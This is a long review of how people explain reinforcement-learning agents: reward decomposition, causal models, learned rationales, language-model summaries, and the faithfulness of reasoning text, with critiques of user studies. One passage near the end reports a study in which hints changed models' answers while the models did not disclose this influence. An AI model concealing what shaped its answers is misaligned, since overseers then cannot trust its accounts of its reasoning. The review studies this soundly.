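Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone with two routes. One leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points on the fifth step, and the other passes four coins worth 1 point each on the second to fifth steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for the chest and 3.52 for the coins. These are close, but the expected rewards over time are very different:

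| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure chest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Coins | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The drone prefers the coins only because they arrive sooner. Without discounting, both routes would be worth 4.

Temporal reward decomposition trains the agent to output such a list for each action. The list has one expected reward for each of the next N steps and a final entry for everything after that:

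Q(s, a) = E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + … + γᴺ⁻¹E[r_N] + E[all later discounted rewards]

The entries add up to the Q-value because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the rewards depend on one another. During training, the first entry moves towards the reward the agent has just received. Each later entry except the last moves towards the discounted value of the entry one place earlier in the next state's list. The last entry moves towards the discounted sum of the last two entries in that list. Towers and colleagues found that training on the total alone did not produce the right entries, which makes sense because many lists have the same total.

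They started from trained deep Q-networks for Atari games and used them as teachers for new versions that predict 25 future rewards. The new agents outscored their teachers in Breakout (399 to 386.9), Space Invaders (1,444 to 1,324) and Ms. Pacman (2,756 to 2,433). Yau and colleagues' proof does not rule out this approach, because retraining gives the network more experience to learn from. The new agent chooses actions by adding up its predicted rewards, so these predictions are part of the calculation behind its choices. It is less certain that they describe the teacher, whose Q-values were close but not identical to the new agent's.

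For the slippery room, suppose that the vase is one move to the right, the dirt two moves to the left, and the exit three moves to the right. Each way of splitting the value would show:

| Display | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Split by source | Dirt +0.5 | Exit +0.75, vase -0.25 |
| Split by move | 0, +0.5, 0 | -0.25, 0, +0.75 |
| Split by source and move | Dirt +0.5 on move 2 | Vase -0.25 on move 1, exit +0.75 on move 3 |

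The split by move shows that going right brings an expected early loss and a later gain, but it doesn't identify the vase as the source of the loss. If the vase and the exit were both two moves away, their rewards would offset each other and the list for "right" would be 0, +0.5, 0, the same as for "left". Splitting by source would still distinguish the two actions. *TalkToAgent* offers both kinds of split, and Towers and colleagues suggest combining them in future work.

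Towers and colleagues also read the expected rewards as probabilities. This works when every reward has the same size. If each one is worth 1, an expected reward of 0.8 means an 80% chance of receiving it. It doesn't work in the robot's room, where rewards differ in size and 0.5 on one move could mean certain dirt or a 50% chance of reaching the exit. Even with equal rewards, entries of 0.5 on two neighbouring moves might refer to one reward that will arrive on one move or the other, or to two independent chances of a reward.

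In the Atari examples, the lists show when the agent expects rewards, which Q-values don't. In one Space Invaders frame, the agent expected a reward about every eight or nine steps, with high confidence in those at steps 6 and 15 and less certainty about when later ones would arrive. In the submarine game Seaquest, the expected rewards for "fire" and for doing nothing differed in one early spike and an opposite spike soon after, then converged. Towers and colleagues infer that an agent that didn't fire immediately would fire a moment later and lose very little. The Q-values of the two actions would have shown only a small difference.

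In one Breakout study, each future reward had its own saliency map. The map for the next step highlighted the ball, while the map for the 40th step placed more weight on the bricks. An ordinary saliency map of the Q-value combines all future rewards, so an object that matters only for distant ones may be hard to find.

The paper did not test whether people could interpret any of the displays. In his thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) recommends these displays for people who know reinforcement learning well and proposes summaries written by a language model for everyone else. The goal-identification study tested a summary of this kind.

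### From reward sources to sentences

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also separate reward by source, but they leave the agent unchanged. They train an additional model, called an influence predictor, for each source. It learns from the agent's own experience with this target:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

When a user asks why the agent did not take another action, the program simulates the agent's path and the path that would follow from the user's suggestion. It averages each source's influence along each path and fills in a sentence template to produce an explanation, for example that the route down passes through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer".

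Unlike reward decomposition, the formula ignores the sign of the reward, and each predictor assumes that the next action will maximise its own source's influence. For a vase, this measures how quickly the robot could reach the vase if it tried. In the robot's first room, with a discount factor of 0.9, an accurate vase predictor would give 1.0 for going right and 0.81 for going up, since the robot could still turn around and hit the vase on its third move. Reward decomposition gives -1.0 and 0, because the robot never hits the vase after going up. An influence predictor therefore shows how close a danger is, which is different from the risk that the agent expects to take.

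The published paper describes two studies with human participants. It reports that people who saw Experiential Explanations predicted agents' actions better than people who saw other standard explanations, and found them more understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and accurate. The figures below come from an earlier manuscript with the same title, by Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), which describes one study in detail.

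The researchers recruited 81 people online and showed them an agent, drawn as a triangle, that had to reach a green square in a small grid. If the agent touched one kind of coloured shape, it lost 1 point and the episode ended, but participants didn't know which kind. In each of three episodes, they predicted whether the agent would go up or down. After the first prediction, the researchers chose the dangerous shape so that every participant's prediction was wrong, then kept it the same for the other two episodes.

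After each prediction, all participants saw the correct answer. One group saw nothing else. The second also saw an Experiential Explanation, and the third also saw a heatmap of the agent's highest value estimate at each position. The fourth also saw two numbers labelled average Q-values, such as 9.85 for going up and 9.69 for going down. Each number was an average of the agent's estimates along one path, so the study did not test how people read the Q-values of two actions in one state.

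| Display | Second episode correct | Third episode correct | Both correct | Average rating for understandability, out of 5 | Comments that described it as useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 90% | 95% | 86% | 4.38 | 81% |
| Value heatmap | 79% | 79% | 63% | 3.00 | 32% |
| Average Q-values | 81% | 81% | 67% | 3.28 | 48% |
| No explanation | 75% | 70% | 55% | | |

Guessing would get both predictions right 25% of the time. Participants with Experiential Explanations did significantly better than those with no explanation, but their lead over the heatmap and Q-value groups was not significant. The groups had only about 20 people each, so the 19-percentage-point difference between the Experiential and Q-value groups amounts to four people.

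The task also favoured the sentences because participants had to find out which shape was dangerous, and the Experiential Explanation included the answer. Participants who saw the numbers or the heatmap had to work it out from the map. Adding a group that saw only the sentence "blue shapes are dangerous" would have shown whether the comparison of paths added anything.

The groups differed more clearly in their ratings. Participants found Experiential Explanations significantly more understandable than heatmaps or Q-values, and significantly more complete and satisfying than heatmaps. Experiential Explanations also had the highest average rating on every question except trust. When explaining their predictions, 71% of the people who saw Experiential Explanations used the kinds of information in them, compared with 21% for heatmaps and 28% for Q-values. Many people in the heatmap and Q-value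 groups relied on what the agent had done before, much as people without an explanation did.

These results measure usefulness to people, and the manuscript tested faithfulness separately. Combining the positive and negative influences identified the agent's chosen action 72% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence exceeded a threshold, and above 90% at higher thresholds. The sentences may therefore be less reliable far from any reward or danger. Their wording is also a risk because "feels safer", like the "aha" label on the Insight signal, may suggest an emotion the agent does not have.

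### Why Q-values can be too high

The values of 9.85 and 9.69 in that study are puzzling because reaching the goal earned at most about 1 point. The researchers may have rescaled the estimates for display, but the manuscript doesn't explain the numbers, and participants had no way to check them.

Q-values can also be too high because of the way agents learn them. The Q-learning update uses the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be one with a positive error. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, independently of the other. At least one will be too high three times out of four, so the average of the higher estimate is

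0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6

With four such actions, it rises to about 0.68. The update passes this excess back to earlier states, where the agent again takes the maximum of several estimates.

Double Q-learning, which Yau and colleagues also adapted to belief maps, is less prone to this error. It keeps two tables of estimates. To update one table, it uses that table to choose the next action and the other to estimate the action's value. If the tables' errors are independent, the second table will not usually overestimate the same action. In the example, the second table's estimate would average 0.5.

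If every action's value is too high by the same amount, the agent makes the same choice, but a viewer will expect it to do better than it can. If the errors differ between actions, the agent may choose the wrong one, and the display will make that choice look sensible.

Decomposing a value estimate by reward source can reveal some of these errors, but it does not correct them. A total of 1.2 may look plausible for a robot that can earn 0.5 for dirt and 1.0 for the exit. If the decomposition attributes all 1.2 to the exit, the estimate must be wrong, because the robot can earn the exit reward only once.

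### What the agent expects and what happens

An estimate that was accurate in training may be wrong later. Suppose someone polishes the slippery floor after training, so that half of the runs to the right now end at the vase. The true value of going right falls to 0, but the display still shows 0.5 until the agent learns from new experience. A split by source would still show +0.75 for the exit and -0.25 for the vase, and this extra detail may make the display more convincing even though it is no more accurate.

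Yau and colleagues show such a difference in blackjack by comparing a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of past games. In one hand, the player had cards worth 7 and the dealer showed a 5. The poorly trained agent's belief map overweighted futures in which taking a card eventually led to a total above 21, so the agent stopped taking cards too early. Simulating its games would reveal this excessive caution, but the belief map also showed the mistaken expectation behind it.

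An agent's belief map can differ from simulation even when the agent has learned nothing false. In the pole-balancing task, the same starting position always led to the same run, yet the belief map spread over many states. The agent received only a coarse description of the pole and cart, so several situations looked identical to it. Yau and colleagues think this explains its greater uncertainty about what would follow.

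Anyone who can run the agent repeatedly can check a displayed value against the returns the agent gets. If the displayed 0.5 is right for the slippery room, the average of 100 runs to the right should usually fall within about 0.2 of it. An average near 0 would show that the estimate is wrong for that room. Repeating the test on the original floor would help explain the error. If the average returned to about 0.5, the polished floor would be the cause, but if it stayed near 0, the agent's estimate was probably too high from the start.

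## Written descriptions and reasons

A sentence such as "the robot goes up to avoid the vase" is easier to read than a pair of Q-values but harder to check. A viewer can check a displayed value by comparing it with the returns from real runs. The sentence gives a reason for the robot's move, and how much a viewer should trust that reason depends on what information the program that wrote it had.

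Programs that write about agents fall into four groups on this basis. The table shows what each might produce for the cleaning robot on its starting square.

| Source of the text | What it has access to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template filled from the policy | The robot's actions and the situations in which it took them | "I go up when there is a vase on my right." |
| Causal model of the environment | A diagram of how actions affect objects and rewards | "I go up rather than right to keep the vase whole, because the goals are an unbroken vase, a clean floor and the exit." |
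| Rationale learned from human speech | The room, the move, and reasons people gave for their own moves | "That vase was right next to me, so I went round it to be safe." |
| Summary by a language model | Logs of many runs and a description of the task | "The robot plans ahead to avoid vases and takes an efficient route to the dirt and the exit." |

These programs write about a choice the robot makes without them, whereas some agents write text while deciding. All four sentences could also be written about the robot that has only learned to start by going up, as long as every recorded room had a vase to the robot's right.

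### Templates filled from the policy

The simplest template only states the action. To explain when or why the robot goes up, a program needs a record of what the robot does in different situations. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build one from observed behaviour, without access to the agent's network or reward function.

A person chooses predicates, which are simple descriptions such as "vase on the right". The program groups all states that fit the same description. It then counts how often the agent takes each action in each group and records which group the agent reaches next. From this data, it can fill in answers about when the agent takes an action, why it took one in a particular state, and what it will do in a given situation.

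Suppose the robot starts 200 runs with a vase on its right and goes up in 196 of them. The program writes that the robot goes up when there is a vase on its right. Someone then adds 50 runs without a vase. If the robot responds to vases, it will go right in most of the new runs, and the description will still fit. If it always starts by going up, it will go up in all 50, and the runs will no longer support mentioning the vase. Additional runs can therefore correct this kind of text.

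A written description can't make up for poorly chosen predicates. If the robot avoids only blue vases and half the vases are blue, a program with no predicate for colour will describe the robot as going up about half the time, as though it chose at random.

These answers also cover only the immediate action. To add longer-term reasons, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let the user propose goals for the agent and then calculate how well the recorded behaviour fits them. When no proposed goal fits part of the behaviour, the user can suggest another, but the explanation can name only goals that someone has thought of. They warn that attributing intentions to an opaque agent is risky, because people base their interpretation on what a human would do. They also describe a conflict between reliability and ease of understanding, since the most reliable explanation would be a detailed breakdown of the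 agent's code, while the easiest to understand might be simplified and possibly misleading.

### Causal models of the environment

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) answer "why" and "why not" questions with a diagram of how actions change the world. Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases, raise an army and attack an opponent. The agent has four actions, and nine variables describe the state of the game.

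A person draws the diagram. One chain of arrows runs from building a supply depot, through the number of depots, to the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. During training, the program fits equations to the agent's stored experience to estimate how much each action changes each variable.

In the paper's example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model calculates that the agent would choose barracks if it had three. The program turns this difference into an explanation that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. To keep explanations short, the program includes only the first and last links of a causal chain.

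The diagram describes the game, so it can correctly show what a depot is for even if the agent builds depots out of habit. The "goal" in the sentence comes from the variables that a person placed next to the rewards. For the cleaning robot, the model would include the fact that going right breaks the vase and reduces the reward. Its explanation for going up would be the vase, even after 50 runs in which the robot went up with no vase present.

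Madumal and colleagues tested whether the model could predict agents' actions, assuming that the agents try to follow the best policy. With the best type of equation for each task, it predicted up to 94.7% of actions in StarCraft II and between 70% and 86% in four simpler tasks. It predicted only 57% of actions in a walking simulation, which involves continuous movements that the model handles poorly. High accuracy shows that the model's account fits the agent's choices, but an agent could make the same choices for other reasons.

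The user study had 120 participants, divided equally among four groups. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of StarCraft II. Three of the groups could ask why the agent had or had not taken particular actions, and the fourth received no explanations. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, earning two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know", so someone who always chose "I don't know" would score 8.

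| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People who saw the standard causal explanations did significantly better than those who saw relevant variables or no explanation. People who saw the detailed version did not do significantly better than either of those groups. When "I don't know" scored zero, the causal group averaged about 5.5 correct answers out of eight, and the group without explanations averaged about 4.2. Participants also saw the relevant part of the causal diagram, so the sentences alone may not account for the improvement.

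Participants rated causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than lists of relevant variables, but didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher. Madumal and colleagues expected better understanding to increase trust, and their abstract lists trust among the measures on which causal explanations did better. But they found no significant difference in how confident people were in the agent or how predictable, reliable and safe they thought it was. They suggest this may be because the agent was not a trustworthy player. If so, an explanation that increased trust would have misled people.

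### Rationales learned from human speech

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained a program to explain moves as a person would. They asked 60 people to play Frogger and give a reason for every move. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds while a microphone recorded the player's reason and software transcribed it. Players could correct the text, reuse a reason when they repeated a move, and review their answers at the end. The researchers collected more than 2,000 moves with reasons.

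They used these pairs to train a type of neural network common in machine translation. It received the game board as a string of symbols, along with the frog's position, latest move and remaining lives, and learned to produce the player's sentence. A narrow-view version received only a 7 × 7 window around the frog, because a Q-learning agent could play well with a limited view. A wide-view version received the whole board. During its training, the researchers randomly replaced about a fifth of the board's squares with dummy values so that the network would not rely on accidental patterns.

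The two versions could produce different reasons for the same move. When the frog moved right, the narrow-view version's reason was that there were cars to the left and in front. The wide-view version's reason was that a more central position would leave more time to react to cars from either side. Both are sensible reasons for a person to move right, but the method does not determine whether either applies to an agent.

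In the first user study, 128 people watched five moves and saw three reasons for each. The program wrote one, another was drawn at random from the players' recordings, and three researchers had chosen the third as the best human answer. Half the participants saw reasons from the narrow-view version and half from the wide-view version. They rated how much each reason made them confident in the character, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it.

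Participants rated the program's reasons significantly higher than the random ones and significantly lower than the best human ones. Scoring higher than the random reasons is easy, since a reason taken from another moment may mention objects that are not there.

In the second study, 65 people compared the two versions of the program directly.

| Question | Preferred narrow view | Preferred wide view |
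|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want after a robot's mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

Most people chose the version that could refer to the whole board. If an agent has a limited view, such a reason might mention a log that the agent had no information about. One participant wanted these explanations after a mistake to "fix a problem within that reasoning". But the reasoning came from a program trained on other people's explanations, so changing the agent to match that reasoning might not fix the fault.

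### What a convincing rationale can show

Ehsan and colleagues say that their rationales don't necessarily reveal how an agent makes decisions, and they accept this loss of accuracy in exchange for quick, accessible text. They still claim that rationales provide insight into why the agent acted. This claim is hard to defend, because the program that writes them receives only the game's state and the agent's move, and its reasons come from people.

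The program receives the same room and the same move whether the cleaning robot responds to the vase or always starts by going up, so it is equally likely to mention the vase in either case. The sentence it writes should therefore not change a viewer's belief about which explanation is true, just as a clip that fits both should not. More recordings and a better network would make the sentence more natural, but it still would not help the viewer tell which explanation is true. The program could also give a convincing reason for each move of an agent that moved at random.

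A rationale can still teach a newcomer something about the game, such as that cars are dangerous. The agent may also have chosen a move for the same reason as the people in the recordings, but showing this would require testing the agent, for example by removing the cars.

The user studies could not provide that test because human players made the moves in the videos, so there was no agent whose reasons participants could get right or wrong. Some participants judged whether a rationale was understandable by asking whether they would have given the same reason themselves, which measures plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

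### Three robots with the same policy

Text can also change people's opinion of an agent when its behaviour stays the same. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, showed participants three robots that crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots followed the same policy, which came from Q-learning, and made identical moves. They differed only in the text beside them:

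- Robot A gave reasons for its moves, written by a program similar to the one for Frogger.
- Robot B announced each move, for example "I will move right".
- Robot C displayed the Q-values for the current state, with nothing to explain what the numbers were or which action each belonged to.

The participants were 96 university students on an AI course, who had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, and 83 people recruited online who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. They watched six videos of the robots succeeding and failing, ranked the robots on five qualities without ties, and explained each ranking. The table shows the statistically significant differences.

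| Quality | People with AI training | People without AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | Reasons above both others | Numbers below both others |
| Friendliness | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers |
| Intelligence | Reasons, then numbers, then announcements | No significant preference |
| Willingness to give a second chance | Reasons above both others | Numbers below both others |
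| Understandability | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers | Numbers below both others |

Across all participants, the odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times as great for reasons as for announcements, and 2.66 times as great for announcements as for numbers. The odds of ranking the numbers higher were 2.15 times as great for people with AI training as for those without.

The students found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers, but thought the robot with numbers was more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. Many took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm or mathematical reasoning. Some expected the numbers to help them find faults, though they could not make sense of them at the time. A few worked out that the robot took the action with the highest number, and fewer guessed that the numbers measured expected reward.

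Some people without AI training took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they were hard to understand. One wrote of the robot with numbers (NR), "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision. People without AI training also valued the plain announcements, because a robot that said it would go right and then did so seemed to be working properly.

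Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. The evidence is stronger for the students, who ranked the numbers above the announcements for intelligence. People without AI training usually ranked the numbers last, and their lack of a clear preference on intelligence may only mean that they disagreed with one another. The researchers quote people who were impressed by the numbers but don't report how many were. They also couldn't assign people to the two groups at random, so something other than AI training may explain the differences between the groups.

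Participants gave their impressions, but the study didn't test whether they could predict a move or find a fault, so the popularity of the robot that gave reasons doesn't show that its text helped anyone understand the policy. Participants enjoyed the robot's personality, including the remark "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!", which contains no information about its choices.

### Explainability pitfalls

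*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) uses an earlier account of this experiment to introduce explainability pitfalls, which are harmful effects of explanations that designers neither intended nor expected, such as misplaced trust or an inflated view of what a system can do. Ehsan and Riedl contrast them with dark patterns, which are designs that deliberately trick users. In the three-robot study, the researchers displayed genuine Q-values in good faith and did not expect unlabelled numbers to make the robot seem more intelligent. A dishonest company could exploit the same effect by displaying invented numbers.

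In their view, a designer who meant no harm is still not excused. But someone has to test an explanation with users to find a pitfall, because the problem lies in how people respond to it, and checking its accuracy is not enough. In this case, a fourth robot with random numbers would have been a useful control. If people had found it just as intelligent, the appearance of numbers would have been enough to impress them.

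Ehsan and Riedl recommend designs that encourage users to reflect, for example by asking what would happen if the situation were different. They also recommend training designers and users to recognise pitfalls. The later paper suggests showing people examples of faulty or meaningless numbers and letting them open a written reason to see the Q-values behind it. Neither paper tests these remedies. Showing a rationale and Q-values together could create another pitfall if users assume that the sentence explains the numbers, even though a separate program wrote the sentence.

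### Summaries written by language models

A language model can describe an agent's behaviour across many runs without training on human explanations of the task. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to summarise the behaviour of seven agents in small grid worlds. One agent looked for a key and unlocked a door as quickly as it could, another did the same task but could see only a 3 × 3 area, and a third moved at random. The other four avoided lava or moving obstacles, opened doors in order, or found a way through walls.

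For each agent, a rule-based program turned the observations and actions from 50 runs into text. The language model received this log, the agent's accumulated reward, and a prompt describing the task. Admoni and colleagues generated ten summaries per agent and compared their meanings numerically. Summaries close to the average tended to be too general and those far from it too specific, so they chose the fifth closest.

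The language model didn't receive the agent's network or Q-values, and it depended on the rule-based program to include everything relevant in the log. Because the prompt described the task, the model might present the task as the agent's goal. For example, if it received a log of the CoinRun agent's training levels and a prompt stating that the task was to collect the coin, it would probably describe the agent as seeking coins.

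To measure errors, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning. Each watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote a summary. The researchers compared the points in the students' summaries with those in the language model's, giving one point for a match and half a point for a partial match. On average, the language model's summaries scored 0.814 for covering the students' points and 0.819 for precision, or how far the students agreed with the model's points.

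A precision of 0.819 means that the students fully or partly rejected between 18% and 36% of the points, depending on how many were partial matches. The students also disagreed. For the agent that avoided moving obstacles, two gave the same summary a precision of 0.69 and the third gave it 0.92. A rejected point might still have been true of the 50 runs in the log, because the students had seen only a short video.

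One summary claimed that the agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", and all three students who assessed the summary rejected this claim. Admoni and colleagues say it may have been invented. The log recorded what the agent could observe and how it moved, but could not record whether it checked for walls.

Claims about behaviour are easier to test. The summary of the fast door-opening agent gave an average of 15 to 25 steps per run, and the measured average was 20.25. The summary also described the rewards as near the maximum, but in 500 runs the agent's average reward was 0.73, and it failed 7% of the time.

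A study with 192 participants then compared the summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. After seeing both kinds of summary, 75.5% of participants thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. In a separate task, participants received either a text or a video summary and chose which of three short clips showed the same agent. Both groups did better than chance on all three questions, but did not differ significantly on any of them. People who read the text were significantly more confident about the agent with the 3 × 3 view, but not significantly more accurate.

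The task tested whether people could recognise behaviour, so it doesn't show whether they had formed correct beliefs about the agent's reasons. Their comments suggest that some had not. One person noticed apparently random turns in the video and wrote that the summary explained why they happened. Another believed the summary revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using". The language model had no access to the agent's code and, like the participants, could only infer a strategy from the agent's behaviour.

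More recent methods aim to give language models better evidence or to check what they write. In *TalkToAgent*, one language model matches the user's question to an explanation tool, and others write code, check it and explain the results. The explanation can then use calculations about the agent, such as which variables affected its action or what outcomes were expected. A qualitative evaluation found that the system interpreted actions well. However, the language model can still misdescribe a correct result.

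*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) proposes extracting rules from a written explanation and testing whether they are correct. For the cleaning robot, "goes up to avoid vases" might become the rule "if there is a vase on the right, go up". The robot that always goes up would pass a test of this rule, so the test would also need rooms without a vase.

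*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) gets its correct answers from model checking, a method that examines every state a system can reach to determine whether a statement about the system is true. In a small enough set of rooms, model checking could establish whether the robot ever breaks a vase. To check whether the robot "plans ahead", someone would first have to define how its behavior would differ if it didn't plan ahead.

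## Reasoning text and logs of language-model agents

Many agents built on language models write text before they act, and that text becomes part of their input. An error in the text can therefore change what the agent does, unlike an error in a description written by a separate program.

A language model produces text in small pieces, each of which depends on all the text before it, including the user's request and the model's own earlier output. A reasoning model writes step-by-step text, often called a chain of thought, before answering or acting. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. This favours reasoning text that leads to correct answers, whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached them.

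Suppose a language model controls the cleaning robot. It receives a description of the room, writes "There is a vase on my right, so I will go around it", and outputs "up". If someone changed the sentence to "The square on my right is empty", the model might output "right" instead. But it may also have chosen "up" directly from the room description, which is still in its input, or from a habit that the sentence doesn't mention.

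*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls the direct route a prompt-to-answer shortcut. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through the text. The paper calls reasoning text sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that matters to the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. The robot's sentence may seem sufficient, because any reader can predict "up" from it. But it is not necessary if the robot would have gone up with any other sentence.

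*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three models, as if the models had written them, to test whether reasoning text influences answers. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the models' answers, and the models systematically failed to disclose this. The paper calls this omission concealment, but a model can omit an influence without intending to hide it.

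### Can readers tell which sentence mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify which sentences in a reasoning text affect later ones. They treat each sentence as a step. A target step t depends on an earlier step c if removing c, and nothing else, makes the model write something with a different meaning at t:

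M(q, all steps before t) ≉ M(q, all steps before t except c)

Here M is the model's next sentence, q is the question, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The definition excludes the step immediately before the target because, if that step were removed, the model would write it again.

The researchers used settings that made the model's output repeatable, so only the removal could change the next sentence. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were. The researchers counted low ratings as a change and high ratings as no change, and excluded borderline cases.

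The texts came from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, working on 15 school-level arithmetic problems from the GSM8K collection. Each of the 50 test questions showed the text up to a target step and marked four earlier steps, exactly one of which affected the target. Participants also saw how the target would begin without that step. All 80 participants had a degree and spoke English as their first language, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

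In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the total distance he runs each week. The target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options restates the problem, including the sprint length, and looks like the source of that step. The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing it changed the model's next sentence, which then began "So first, maybe I should find". Removing the restatement didn't have this effect, probably because the original problem was still in the model's input.

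In another text, the model calculates the price of 16 glasses with a discount and then writes, "Wait, is that right?" At least half the participants chose the calculation of the discounted price as the step that influenced this question, but the influential step was the opening, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers removed the opening, the model went on to state the total instead of writing the question.

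Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% expected by chance. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and neither did people familiar with reasoning text. Spending longer on a question didn't help.

Participants often agreed on a wrong answer. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, and that option was correct 40% of the time. This figure comes from the paper's results section. The abstract gives 42%, but 42% of 25 is not a whole number. Across all 50 questions, the most popular option was correct 20 times, also 40%. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, so the group's choices contained some information, but too little to rely on.

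Participants' overall average combines very different scores for the two models, 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. They could therefore identify some of the dependencies in DeepSeek-R1's texts, but plausible wrong options seem to have misled them on Qwen-3's. With only about 25 questions per model, the researchers' choice of questions may explain part of the difference.

### What a low score leaves open

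Readers had to identify what would change the next sentence, not the answer. Both models solved all the problems, and James's total would probably have been 540 metres even without the influential step. A reader who followed the arithmetic perfectly could still score no better than chance.

Removing one step at a time can also miss steps that influence the robot's action. If the robot's text mentions the vase twice, deleting either mention may change nothing because the other remains. Neither mention would then count as influential, even if deleting both would make the robot hit the vase.

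People can also learn useful things from reasoning text without knowing which step caused which. In one of Levy and colleagues' examples, a house rises in value by 150%, and the text goes back and forth over whether to add the 150% to the original price. A reader learns that the problem is easy to misread and can check which interpretation the model uses. *ReTrace* (Felder, 2025) found that interactive diagrams of reasoning text helped people understand it more accurately and with less effort than the raw text did. Understanding the text better does not show which parts of it affected the answer.

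Levy and colleagues' results show that careful reading is a poor way to trace how one sentence in a model's reasoning led to another. For example, someone who wants to know why a model stopped to check its work may confidently point to the wrong sentence.

### How difficulty changes the role of the text

In school arithmetic, a model's reasoning text may have little effect on its answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems a model had solved correctly, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the written step had not determined the result. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, gave a wrong answer instead.

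| Problem set | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answers after an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The inserted errors were changed numbers or operations in GSM8K and false statements in the other sets. But when Jia and Mu used numerical errors in a harder arithmetic task, 64.5% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer, about 16 times the rate for GSM8K. The influence of reasoning text therefore seems to depend heavily on how hard the task is for the model. A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning was less likely to follow the errors, and difficulty affected it less. Jia and Mu note that their test measures how strongly the text constrains what comes next, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

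Levy and colleagues' problems came from GSM8K, so their participants were looking for influential steps in texts that may have mattered little to the answers. People might do better on harder problems, but Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give a reason for doubt. They treat the language model as a policy, the text so far as the state s, and the next step as the action a. The reward is 1 if the model reaches the same final answer as in the original run and 0 otherwise. The importance of a step is its advantage:

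A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability of reaching that answer before the step, and Q(s, a) is the probability after it. If the robot would output "up" in 70% of continuations before it writes the sentence about the vase and in 95% afterwards, the sentence has an advantage of 0.25.

Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities by generating 50 continuations from each point in a text. In one geometry solution, two steps suggested in similar words that there might be a mistake. The first had no effect on the probability of the final answer, but the second, which questioned the position of a particular point, increased it from about 52% to 94%.

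The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In their main test, on mathematical solutions from a small Qwen model, only 1.8% of steps qualified. On easier problem sets, fewer solutions had any consequential steps.

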